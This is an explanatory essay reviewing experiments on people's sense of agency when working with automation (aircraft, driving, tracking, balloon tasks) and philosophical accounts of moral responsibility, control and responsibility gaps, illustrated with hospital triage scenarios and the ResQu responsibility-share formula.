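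There are several reasons to doubt this conclusion. The differences between leaders and followers were small, and the test of whether they varied between intervals was not significant (p = 0.094). The researchers also compared leaders with followers rather than with people who weren't involved, so equal estimates of the last interval could mean that neither person experienced binding, as the researchers believe, or that both did. Finally, leaders chose when to act while followers had to react, and free choice may strengthen binding. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that the final tone may have come too late or after too many other events.

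### Giving instructions to a computer

Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. They ran both of their studies online, the first because of COVID-19 restrictions.

In the first study, which analysed data from 35 people, participants pressed a key, which produced a beep. A synthetic voice then spoke a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In the specific condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the general condition, they pressed the spacebar and the computer picked a direction at random. Participants estimated the interval from key press to beep, from beep to voice, or from voice to movement.

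The average error was clearly negative for the first interval, close to zero for the second and clearly positive for the third. The researchers concluded that participants felt agency over the beep but not over the movement. Whether participants had chosen the direction made no significant difference.

They saw two weaknesses in this design: the beep came between the instruction and the computer's response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. In the second study, they removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which participants moved a small ghost left or right to gain or lose ten points. An arrow key again determined the direction, while the spacebar left it to chance. Participants estimated the interval from key press to voice or from voice to movement. After 18 trials, they also rated how much they felt they had caused the ghost to move, from 0 ("I did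 not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement").

The researchers analysed data from 47 of the 50 participants. When they could choose, these 47 chose the points 99% of the time.

| | Computer's spoken response | Ghost's movement |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimates | −42 ms | +31 ms |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | −71 to −12 ms | −1 to +62 ms |
| Significantly different from zero? | Yes (p = 0.006) | No (p = 0.059) |
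| Effect of choosing the direction on the estimates | Not significant | Not significant |
| Judgement of having caused it | Not asked | Mostly yes with an arrow key, mostly no with the spacebar |

Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's immediate response but not over the final outcome, although they judged that they had caused the outcome if their instruction was specific. The points don't explain these judgements, because participants who pressed the spacebar gave low ratings whether they won or lost.

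The result about judgements is more convincing than the one about estimates, because the meaning of zero in the estimates is unclear. People's errors depended on the interval's length, so the researchers calculated the expected error for each length and analysed the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and expected errors. Residuals average about zero across all trials by construction. Suppose people underestimated the first interval by 90 ms and an equally long second interval by 10 ms. The average error would be −50 ms, and the residuals would be −40 and +40 ms. The second interval would look stretched although people had perceived it as shorter than it was. The study therefore shows that errors differed very clearly between the two intervals, but not that there was no binding for the second. Showing that would have required a baseline, such as estimates from people who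 watched the computer play by itself.

The second interval also began with the computer's voice rather than the participant's key press. If the key press made both the voice and the ghost's movement seem 50 ms earlier, the interval between them would seem unchanged, even though the participant had bound the movement to their own action. Asking participants to estimate the whole interval from key press to movement would have tested this binding more directly.

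The judgements, by contrast, matched the participants' actual control over the ghost's direction. Participants determined the direction every time they pressed an arrow key, but had no influence on it when they pressed the spacebar. The spacebar also made the ghost move, but participants seem to have taken the question to be about its direction. In this experiment, then, the judgements were a better guide to actual control than the interval estimates, which are supposedly the deeper measure but didn't reflect this difference at all. However, participants could see on every trial whether the ghost went the way they had chosen, and people who work with automated systems often can't see the effects of their instructions so clearly.

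Didion and colleagues limit their claims because they couldn't check whether participants followed the instructions about headphones and distractions, and because a ghost that collects points is much simpler than a medical system. They still suggest that designers who want people to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions shouldn't rely on the feeling of agency, and should give people opportunities to reflect.

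### What a questionnaire can capture

A questionnaire about subjective control records a judgement, even if it uses the word "feel", as the driving simulator's statement about having sufficient control does. People answer after the event, so they have time to consider what happened and who was in charge. Van den Bosch and colleagues propose showing team leaders key moments of the task again. The leaders' answers would still be judgements, though based on more information.

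People can even answer such questions without having acted. In Yang, Patel and colleagues' *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), 21 people rated six statements about control, intention, responsibility and related matters for four household robots they only imagined using. Their ratings were internally consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.85), and they expected to have much more agency with a robot they had programmed themselves than with a fully autonomous one. These answers may be useful to a designer, but they cannot reflect a feeling of agency over a real robot.

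This may not be much of a loss when a program works through the night on a physician's instructions. In Haggard and colleagues' experiment, binding had almost disappeared at a delay of 650 ms. Other researchers have found it at delays of up to four seconds, but a bed assignment may come nine hours after the instruction. Any sense of control the physician has over that assignment is almost certainly a judgement, and the right way to find out about it is to ask the physician.

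The question has to be about agency, though, not contentment or a good overview. Researchers would do best to ask about particular patients: "Did your instructions affect where this patient went?" and "Where would the patient have gone if you had said something else?" The answers would be judgements of agency, and researchers could check them against the program's log.

The feeling of agency matters more when the physician and the program act within seconds of each other, as when the physician overrides a recommendation and the card moves immediately. Researchers could ask the physician to estimate how long the card took to move, and compare the answer with estimates from trials in which the program moved it by itself. But this would at best show how the click felt, not whether the physician believed they had any influence over who got the bed.

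## Does automation reduce felt control, and does felt control match real control?

The experiments with keys and tones mostly compared people who acted with people who didn't, but automation usually takes over only some of the steps between noticing a problem and solving it. How much control people feel seems to depend on which steps they lose, how well the work goes, and how researchers measure the feeling.

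### Automating an aircraft task step by step

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) asked 13 people to keep a simulated aircraft clear of other traffic. They came from the French aerospace lab but had no particular expertise in flying. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the display marked it with a red circle. The next steps were to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

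In four blocks of nine trials, the computer took over none of these steps, only the choice, the choice and the entry, or all three. Participants estimated the time between engagement and message. After each block, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each additional step the computer took over, the time estimates became longer and the ratings fell. The longer estimates mean weaker intentional binding.

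In three of the four blocks, participants finished by pressing the same button, and only what they had done beforehand differed. A physician who clicks "approve" on a program's recommendation may therefore feel less agency over the result than one who worked out the same decision before clicking.

The ratings support this better than the time estimates do. Choosing and entering a heading takes effort, and busy people tend to perceive time as passing faster, so the estimates could have changed even if the sense of agency had not. In the fully automatic block, participants didn't press a button and judged the time from a light and a sound instead. Automation also made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay, although binding in the key-and-tone experiments was strongest at short delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a time window that varies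 from task to task, but they didn't test this.

Ratings also fell with automation in an experiment by Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*. Their 43 participants inflated virtual balloons for money. Each pump added to the winnings, but a balloon that burst paid nothing. The computer did the pumping in every condition, and participants could stop it whenever they liked. The conditions differed only in how the pumping started:

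| How the pumping started | Average felt control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Participant chose the key and the moment | 5.12 |
| Participant chose the moment, computer chose the key | 4.58 |
| Participant pressed a prescribed key when prompted | 4.10 |
| Pumping started by itself | 3.77 |

Participants decided when the pumping stopped in all four conditions, and their winnings depended on that decision. Their felt control dropped by more than a point even though they had lost no power over the money. But they were asked about control of "the inflation", which includes starting it, so the lower ratings may have been accurate. Participants also saw before each balloon how its inflation would start. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, warn that people who notice that conditions differ tend to rate them differently, even when they feel the same in each.

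### Help that increases felt control

Automation doesn't always make people feel less in control. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, ran two experiments with 30 people each, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer reduced their errors by a fixed percentage:

displayed error = (1 − a) × joystick error

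Here a is the level of automation. At 90%, a joystick position that would have put the cursor 100 pixels off centre without automation put it only 10 pixels off. At 100%, the cursor stayed in the centre whatever the participant did. The researchers didn't tell participants about the automation. After each trial, participants rated how much control they had over the cursor and how well they had done.

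Participants felt more control with 33% automation than with none. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, felt control did not differ significantly from the level without automation. It was lower only at 95% and 100%, but participants rated their own performance highest with full automation.

At 90% automation, moving the joystick had a tenth of its normal effect on the cursor, yet people felt about as much control as they did without help. Ueda and colleagues explain this by proposing that doing well increases the sense of agency, while the kind of mismatch the comparator model describes reduces it. With very strong automation, the cursor follows the bar so much better than the participant could that the mismatch outweighs the success.

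Participants' ignorance of the automation may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt more control with a computer's help even when they knew about it.

Another reason may be that the computer was programmed to do what the participants were trying to do. Anyone who had tried to steer the cursor off the bar at 90% automation would soon have noticed how little the joystick did. A physician whose program corrects small mistakes without telling them could also feel fully in control until the program's output first conflicts with their judgment about a patient.

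Another difference is that the automation in the aircraft task took over whole steps, while in this tracking task it made participants' own movements more successful. Participants had to keep moving the joystick, because the cursor disappeared if they stopped for more than a second. People probably lose the sense of agency when a machine acts instead of them and keep it when a machine helps their own actions succeed. The two tasks differ in many other ways, though, so this is only a plausible reading.

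### Reliable and unreliable assistants

A program can also be unreliable. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) showed people a cloud of dots drifting left or right, partly hidden among randomly moving dots. They had to avoid the cloud by pressing the arrow key for the opposite direction. In some trials they chose for themselves, and in others they had to press the key that one of three programs had chosen. The programs differed in how often they were right. In half the trials, the program also displayed its confidence level. A tone followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay.

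The 34 people in the analysis underestimated the delay by 159 ms on average with the least reliable program and by 127 ms with the most reliable one. Reliability made a difference only when the program displayed its confidence. When the program didn't display its confidence, participants underestimated the delay by 156 ms if they had to follow the program and by 121 ms if they chose freely.

It is hard to believe that binding measures felt control, because that would mean people feel most in control with a bad assistant, and sometimes more in control when the machine decides for them. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that an unreliable program makes people put more effort into the task, and that binding reflects this effort. If so, binding isn't a good measure of how much control people feel. Participants' satisfaction with the program, which the researchers link to felt control, showed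 the opposite pattern, averaging 39 for the least reliable program and 74 for the most reliable. The tone also followed every key press, whoever had made the choice and whether or not it was right, so we can learn little about the choice itself from the estimates.

When Chen and Zhang asked people directly, felt control rose with reliability. In another version of the balloon game, a program could warn 51 participants that a balloon was about halfway to bursting. Average ratings of felt control were 3.46, 3.72 and 3.91 when the warning appeared for 20%, 50% and 80% of balloons. Chen and Zhang think their result differs from the dot experiment because their program missed warnings while the other gave false alarms. But the program in the dot experiment chose a direction, which was right or wrong, and gave no alarms. A simpler explanation is that the dot experiment measured binding, while Chen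 and Zhang asked people how they felt.

The higher ratings may also have been accurate, because the warnings gave participants more power over the result. Each balloon burst somewhere between the 20th and the 80th pump, and the warning came 45% to 55% of the way to that point. A participant who saw it at the 20th pump could work out that the balloon would burst between about the 36th and the 44th. Participants pumped further when warnings were more reliable. Chen and Zhang call this greater risk-taking, but the number of burst balloons didn't change significantly, so participants may simply have used the information well.

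### The four properties of meaningful human control

The Delft driving study by George and colleagues compares what people felt with what they did. The researchers took their questions from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who translate tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can work towards:

- The system has an explicit moral operating domain and stays within it. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. This property adds the question of where it ought to. A hospital might decide, for example, that a program shouldn't triage children even if it could.
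- People and machines have compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge. If the driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software has left the steering to the driver, nobody is steering.
- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Their responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A driver may take over at any time, but one who has stopped following the traffic has authority without ability. Ability also depends on having the right tools and enough time.
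- The machine's actions link to people who know they are responsible. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and investigators should be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think the boundaries of the moral domain will remain blurred because people disagree about morals, so a system can't simply pass or fail on it. Humans have to decide when the system should deviate from those boundaries.

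### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcyclist

The Delft drivers were 23 to 36 years old and came from the university. They wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. On a two-lane country road with oncoming traffic, they had to overtake nine slower vehicles. The car drove at a constant 50 km/h, and the drivers had no pedals.

After one drive without automation, each person drove eight times with it, four times in each of two modes. In the shared mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. In the handover mode, the automation switched off when the driver pushed firmly enough, and gradually returned after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

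In every automated drive, the automation at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver hadn't intervened. The researchers had told drivers that the system was still in development and that they would have to step in when it behaved unsafely.

After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from the four properties, though none concerned the moral domain, which was the same in both modes. The other two were about safety and trust. The researchers had predicted 15 links between the five ratings and the drivers' behaviour:

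| What drivers rated | Behaviour expected to predict it | Links confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Having sufficient control | Reaction time, strongest push on the wheel, steering corrections, jerkiness, closeness to collision | None |
| The car understood my intentions | Opposing forces on the wheel, takeovers | Opposing forces |
| I understood the car | Opposing forces, steering corrections | None |
| Working together | Opposing forces, strongest push, steering corrections, takeovers | None |
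| Feeling responsible | Takeovers, deviation from the automation's path | None |

The one confirmed link was that drivers felt less understood when they and the automation pushed against each other more. Reaction time was also significantly related to felt control, but drivers who reacted slowly felt more in control, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

With 15 independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is about 54% even if no link is real. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.003. The link between opposing forces and feeling understood meets this stricter threshold (p = 0.001), but the link between slow reactions and felt control doesn't (p = 0.014). The second finding should be repeated before anyone builds a theory on it. Where the tests found no link, that isn't strong evidence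 that none exists, because the sample was small and most measures were averages or totals for a whole drive, while the moments that mattered lasted only seconds.

If the result is real, complacency could explain it, since people who feel in control may pay less attention. George and colleagues doubt this because drivers in the shared mode felt more in control and also reacted faster, but that doesn't rule it out. Suppose two drivers in the shared mode react after 0.8 and 1.0 seconds and rate their control at 7 and 8, while two in the handover mode react after 1.8 and 2.0 seconds and rate theirs at 5 and 6. The shared mode has faster reactions and higher ratings, yet within each mode the slower driver feels more in control. The researchers' analysis adjusted for the mode, so it could have picked up this pattern.

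They also suggest that late reactions need larger corrections, which may feel more like control. Drivers gave their ratings after the drive, so a dramatic rescue could have influenced the ratings. If so, drivers should also have felt more control after coming closer to a collision, but the study found no link between the two.

With shared steering, drivers felt more in control, reacted faster and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist than in the other mode. The researchers detected reactions differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in reaction speed but doesn't affect the safety margin. Felt control and performance can therefore improve together, even if one driver's rating is a poor guide to how well that driver did.

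The ratings of feeling understood are harder to trust. The automation followed a recorded path with fixed settings and never adapted to anyone. Yet some drivers said it understood them or anticipated their manoeuvres, for example because the wheel offered little resistance. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to make people feel understood. This is useful to designers, but it means a high rating doesn't show that the driver and the car have compatible representations.

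### Lottery tickets

The best-known research on false feelings of control is about games of chance, not machines. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, proposed that people become too confident in these games when the games share features with games of skill, such as choice or competition. In Langer's most famous experiment, as described by Clark and Wohl (2021), office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Twenty-seven workers chose their own ticket, and 26 received one that matched a chooser's. When the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back just before the draw, choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others asked for $1.96.

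If the asking price reflected only how likely people thought they were to win, those who chose their tickets must have rated their chances more than four times as high as those who didn't. But people may also be reluctant to sell a ticket because they would hate to see it win afterwards, and this reluctance may be stronger for a ticket they picked themselves. Even the people who hadn't chosen their tickets wanted about twice what they had paid.

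The effect has also been hard to reproduce. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article that reported four failed attempts. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted. When it seemed to, this was because some participants already believed that the options weren't identical.

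People misjudge their control in both directions. Collins's post, also titled *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes research in which a mouse click changed the colour of a screen with varying reliability. People whose clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time tended to overestimate their control, while those whose clicks worked 85% of the time underestimated it. Part of this needs no psychological explanation, since someone with no control can't underestimate it. Still, the research shows that people can have real control even when they rate it as low.

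### Controls that do nothing

Being allowed to choose is probably not enough to make people feel in control. They may also need something that seems like a response, such as the sound of a fan when they turn up a disconnected thermostat.

In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) tested such a response in their moving-circle task, where the circle again stopped automatically in most trials. This time, 24 participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they had stopped it themselves. In half of the automatic trials, the circle briefly flashed white when they pressed the key, though the flash was unrelated to stopping.

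Participants rated their control at 5.82 without the flash and 6.08 with it, compared with 6.80 when the key really worked as a brake. The flash therefore raised ratings by about a quarter of the difference between no control and real control, and by nearly a third in a second experiment. The effect depended on a close connection with the action. Flashes at random times lowered the ratings, and a white square that appeared above the circle didn't raise them significantly. When participants knew that they always controlled the circle, the flash made no difference.

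The ratings without the flash are perhaps more surprising. People gave themselves nearly 6 out of 10 for stopping a circle they had no influence over, only about one point less than when they actually stopped it.

Nakashima and Kumada also report that the flash helped most with people whose ratings dropped most under automation (a correlation of 0.43). This could be an artefact, because they calculated both the drop and the improvement by subtracting the same rating, the one for automatic trials without a flash. If that rating happens to be too low for some people, both differences become larger for them, so the two would correlate even if the flash helped everyone equally.

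The experiments measured felt control rather than satisfaction, so they don't show that people would be happier with a control that only flashes. Nakashima and Kumada think such responses could be justified if they keep operators involved, but warn that the responses may make people careless and that designers who use them would be deceiving people.

### Keeping people involved without misleading them

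The argument for protecting felt control is that people who lose it may stop paying attention while they are still needed. Wen and colleagues apply this to partly automated cars, whose drivers have to watch the road and intervene. Some Tesla drivers have reportedly fallen asleep with Autopilot on. In another study, reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but some still failed to prevent a crash. Wen and colleagues conclude that drivers' mental engagement matters most.

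This shows that disengagement is a danger, but not that losing the sense of agency causes it. Having little to do could cause both. If so, making drivers feel more in control without giving them more to do wouldn't keep them alert.

Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small contribution may be enough to preserve operators' sense of agency. In their tracking task, a tenth of the normal influence was enough. But suppose a car reduced its driver's steering errors by 90% and the automation then failed. An error that would have moved the car 10 centimetres off course with the automation working would now move it a metre. A driver who had felt fully in control would have had little reason to expect this.

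Both mistakes about control can do harm. Eva felt in control, so she never called a technician, even though her changes to the triage program had no effect. A physician who wrongly believes that the override button is disconnected won't press it when a patient needs a bed. Making them both feel more in control would help the second physician but not Eva's patients.

More accurate feedback would help both physicians. Eva's screen confirmed that she had entered new priorities. Much like the flash of the circle, this was a real response to her action, but not the one that mattered. A better screen would list the patients whose beds had changed because of her action. Eva would have seen an empty list and rightly felt less in control. The other physician could try the override on a simulated patient at the start of the shift and see that it works.

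## How much control does responsibility require?

Eva went home believing she had run the triage program well, although none of her changes had any effect. If a patient died that night because the program assigned beds in order of arrival, her confidence wouldn't make her responsible for the death. She might still have to answer for never checking whether her changes worked. Whether these judgements are right depends on how much control, and what kind, moral responsibility requires.

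### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers think a person is morally responsible for an action if and only if two conditions are met, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over the action and been sufficiently aware of what they were doing and what might follow.

Responsibility requires control over the ethically important parts of a system. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, points out that someone in the control loop may be able to influence some parts of a system but not others that matter more ethically. For example, a physician may be able to choose between two wards but have no say in which patients the program sends home, even though those decisions are the most likely to kill someone.

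The need for awareness explains why people can cause harm without deserving blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Their ignorance may excuse them. A physician who moves a patient to a bed with a hidden fault in its oxygen supply has the same excuse.

This condition requires less than knowledge. Philosophers mostly write about awareness or true belief instead, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. Suppose a physician correctly suspects, on a hunch, that the program has misread a record, but approves its recommendation anyway. She can't plead ignorance, even though she didn't know about the error.

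Ignorance is also a poor excuse when it is the person's own fault. Eva's screen confirmed every change, so on her first night she had good reason to think her changes were taking effect. But she should have become suspicious after a month in which patients always got beds in order of arrival, whatever she entered.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* mentions that some philosophers treat awareness as part of control. This view has some appeal for automated systems, because an override that nobody knows about is hardly better than none. A hospital still has good reason to distinguish awareness from control, since a better screen helps a physician who lacks information but not one whose override button doesn't work.

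### The power to do otherwise

One kind of control over an action is the ability to do something else instead. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility doesn't require this ability. In his example, Jones is considering an action that Black wants him to perform. Black can interfere with Jones's thinking, and will do so if Jones shows any sign of deciding against the action. Jones decides to go ahead for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed.

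Critics ask how Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, prior causes determined it, and people who think such causes rule out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Frankfurt's later reply that making an action unavoidable is different from bringing it about. Black made the action unavoidable, but Jones's own reasons brought it about.

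A hospital version avoids the problem of predicting decisions. Iris has one bed and two equally ill patients, one of whom gives the hospital a lot of money. She assigns the bed to the donor because she hopes for a promotion. Without her knowledge, an administrator has installed software that would have reversed her instruction if she had chosen the other patient. Iris was free to choose differently, but the donor would have got the bed anyway. Blaming her only for her choice, and not for its result, seems too lenient, because the donor got the bed through her instruction, which she gave for a bad reason.

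Fischer and Ravizza's theory underlies the two conditions of meaningful human control. They call the power to bring about a different result "regulative control", but they think responsibility requires only "guidance control", in which the action comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and responds to reasons. A mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit. It becomes a person's own when they accept that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for what it produces. Desires implanted by brainwashing would not meet this condition.

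It is difficult to say how responsive the mechanism must be, but it isn't enough that some possible reason would change the person's mind. A physician who would reconsider a decision only if the patient were her brother is responding to a reason, but hardly in the way that responsibility demands. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the person to recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand. They require less for acting on those reasons. The mechanism need only be capable of acting on at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise, so they can blame people who see what they ought to do and don't do it.

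To find out whether Iris had guidance control, we hold her actual way of deciding fixed and imagine she had different reasons. The administrator's software played no part in what happened, so we leave it out. If the other patient had been much sicker, Iris's deliberation could have led her to give that patient the bed, so she had guidance control, though not regulative control.

This affects the test of control in which testers change an instruction and watch what the team does. Iris and Sem would both fail it, Iris because the administrator's software would reverse any new instruction, and Sem because his program ignored his instructions. But Iris's instruction assigned the bed, while Sem's had no effect. If the testers switch off the administrator's software and repeat the test, Iris passes and Sem still fails, so this version is more informative about responsibility.

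Passing this test doesn't show that the physician could have chosen to give the other instruction. Philosophers once proposed that people can do otherwise if they would do otherwise had they chosen to. The standard counterexample is someone with an overwhelming compulsion, who would have acted differently if they had chosen to but was unable to make that choice. Similarly, a program may be ready to obey any instruction from a physician who is too paralysed by panic to choose one.

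### Does responsibility need subjective, normative or moral control?

A physician who wrongly believes that the override button is disconnected feels that she has no control. Suppose the program sends a severely ill man home, she doesn't press the button, and he dies. She had the power to save him, but she has a good excuse if a technician told her that evening that the button was broken, though not if she could have tested it in ten seconds and never bothered.

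Her excuse depends on what she believed, though, not on how she felt. A colleague who knows that the button works may feel like a spectator after approving hundreds of recommendations. If he lets the same patient go home, the feeling may explain his inaction, but it doesn't excuse it. *Owning what one did not make* draws a similar distinction for people who create works with AI. It predicts that those who feel they had little influence over a work will feel less obliged to explain it, but it doesn't suggest that they lose any duties.

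Eva, by contrast, felt in control but wasn't. She isn't responsible for the assignments, but she may be responsible for what she tried to do. If she had told the program to put foreign patients last, the software fault would have protected them, but she would still be to blame. According to the encyclopedia's notes on the epistemic condition, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman denies that consequences add anything to blameworthiness. On his view, Eva would deserve exactly as much blame as a physician whose program had obeyed the same order. Anyone who thinks results matter will blame the other physician more. On both views, Eva's feeling of control is irrelevant, so subjective control seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility.

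Normative control matters when someone blames a physician for the team's breach of a rule. Such blame is usually unfair if the physician couldn't have made the team comply. Sem couldn't make his program follow the new rule about waiting times, so the violations themselves aren't his fault. But he could have reported the problem or stopped using the program, and he may be responsible for doing neither.

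But people can be responsible even where no authority has issued rules. A physician in a field hospital without guidelines can still treat patients unjustly. Daan, who enforced a guideline he rejected, is responsible for enforcing it whether or not the guideline was right. He can argue that obeying it was his duty, but that justification presupposes that he had control.

Moral control is closer to what responsibility requires because it concerns whether a person's own view of right and wrong can affect the team. When the hospital's update made the program reject every instruction that broke the guidelines, Noor could no longer act on her conscience in those cases, and it would be unfair to blame her for the program following the guidelines.

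Even so, a person can be responsible without moral control. Iris could not have made the team act on better values, because the administrator's software would have overruled her if she had decided to follow her conscience. She is still to blame for acting on worse values. Moral control also depends on how well the team's actions match the person's values, whatever they are, whereas guidance control depends on whether the person can recognise and act on reasons, including reasons against those values. The prejudiced operator who ranks men below women is responsible for the result if he is capable of seeing what is wrong with it.

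None of the three kinds of control is therefore always necessary for responsibility. A person is responsible for what the team does only if their own decision contributes to it, they make that decision in a way that responds to reasons, and they are sufficiently aware of what they are contributing to. A person who meets these conditions often has normative or moral control too, and lacking such control is often part of an excuse.

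### Responsibility without constant attention

A driver who brakes for a child before having time to think is acting from habit, but the habit responds to a good reason. Guidance control doesn't require the person to be conscious of every step. People can therefore arguably take part responsibly in a human-agent team without continuously and consciously controlling it. A physician who writes careful instructions in the evening, has the program wake her if anything unusual happens and accepts that she must answer for the results may be acting more responsibly than one who watches a screen until she can no longer take anything in. The tracing condition of meaningful human control fits this view, since it allows responsibility to be traced to a decision made before the shift.

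Instructions from the evening before can make the physician responsible only for what she could reasonably have foreseen, and only if she has a real opportunity to step in when she notices a problem. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report about people who work with drone swarms, Longo (2026) describes how organisations turn oversight rules into prompts that operators have to confirm. Operators may then remain formally responsible, Longo warns, while losing the practical conditions for interrupting the system, dissenting from it or interpreting the situation differently. A physician can be responsible without paying constant attention, but she does seem to need those conditions.

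### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know and control what it will do. A machine that keeps learning during use changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behaviour.

Suppose a triage program learns from a year of hospital records and starts sending home patients with a rare combination of mild symptoms, and one of them dies. The developers had tested the program thoroughly, the hospital had monitored it, and the physician saw no sign of trouble. Yet the death wasn't simply bad luck, because the program had selected this patient to be sent home. Blaming the program makes little sense. Battaglia argues that responsibility belongs to a practice in which people demand reasons from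 one another, and that machines can't respond to blame with justification or remorse. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

One reply is that people can foresee a risk without being able to predict the details. The hospital couldn't have known which patient the program would misjudge, but anyone who lets a program rewrite its own rules can expect it to learn something wrong eventually. *In the loop, out of sync* cites Köhler and colleagues' argument that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. The hospital was negligent if nobody there reviewed what the program had learned, and its managers were reckless if they knew the lack of review was dangerous and went ahead anyway.

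A defender of Matthias can insist that everyone in the example was careful. Even then, if the risk wasn't worth taking, whoever decided to take it is at fault. If it was worth taking, the death resembles one from a rare reaction to a well-tested drug, which is terrible, but people don't usually call it a gap in responsibility.

Peter Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when they occur and why they would be bad. He argues against the worries that gaps would have harmful consequences and that they would violate the rules of just conduct in war. This is a serious challenge, because a gap is troubling only if someone ought to have been responsible. The family of the dead patient may want someone to blame, but they may be owed only an explanation, compensation and a safer program, all of which they can get even if nobody deserves blame.

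Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is a gap. He regards responsibility as a set of practices that can adapt to new technology. People can demand an explanation from the developers, hold the hospital to account, and correct the program or withdraw it from use. Someone who identifies responsibility with deserved blame will object that these practices are not responsibility in that sense.

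The sceptics seem right about most cases, but the responsible person can still be hard to find. Twenty people may each have made a mistake so small that none of them deserves much blame for a death. *In the loop, out of sync* notes that both sides have a reason to want meaningful human control, because sceptics can accept this difficulty and those who believe in responsibility gaps accept that such control can prevent them. It also matters whose responsibility is in question. Even if the hospital was negligent, the physician on duty may have lacked both the control and the information she would need to be responsible.

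### Measuring the human's share

Douer and Meyer use the term "responsibility gap" for a narrower problem, the difficulty of dividing causal responsibility between people and machines. Their Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, calculates the human's share as

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the action that the team finally takes and Y stands for everything the automation contributed, including what it sensed, how it analysed this and what it recommended. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

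H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over all possible results, and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. The formula therefore gives the fraction of the total uncertainty that remains once we know the automation's contribution, and the model attributes that fraction to the human.

Suppose a program recommends treatment A or B equally often, and the physician overrides it at random in 10% of cases. The team then chooses A and B equally often, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, there is a 90% chance the team will follow it and a 10% chance it won't. The remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47 bits, so the physician's share is about 47%.

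This is a lot for someone who only overrules the program at random. The table shows how physicians who behave differently would score with the same program. In the third row, the program misreads as many records when it recommends A as when it recommends B.

| What the physician does | Share |
|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0% |
| Rolls a ten-sided die and overrides the program on a 1 | 47% |
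| Overrides the 10% of recommendations that rest on a misread record | 47% |
| Ignores the program and tosses a coin | 100% |
| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0% |

The formula measures how far the physician's choices vary independently of the program, whatever the reason, so a physician who reads the records can score the same as one who rolls a die. A physician who reverses every recommendation scores 0% because her choices are perfectly predictable from the program's, even though she changes every patient's treatment. A physician who checks everything and would correct any mistake also scores 0% in a month when the program makes none. The size of the share is therefore not evidence of whether a physician has guidance control.

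The model is more useful for showing how little difference a person with formal authority may make. Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon system whose operator has the final word on every target. They assume the operator is rational and wants the same results as the system's designers. When the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%. Ignoring time pressure, it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it. The share is much higher if the operator and the designers disagree about which errors are worse, because the operator then has reason to ignore even a very accurate system.

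### A tank of milk

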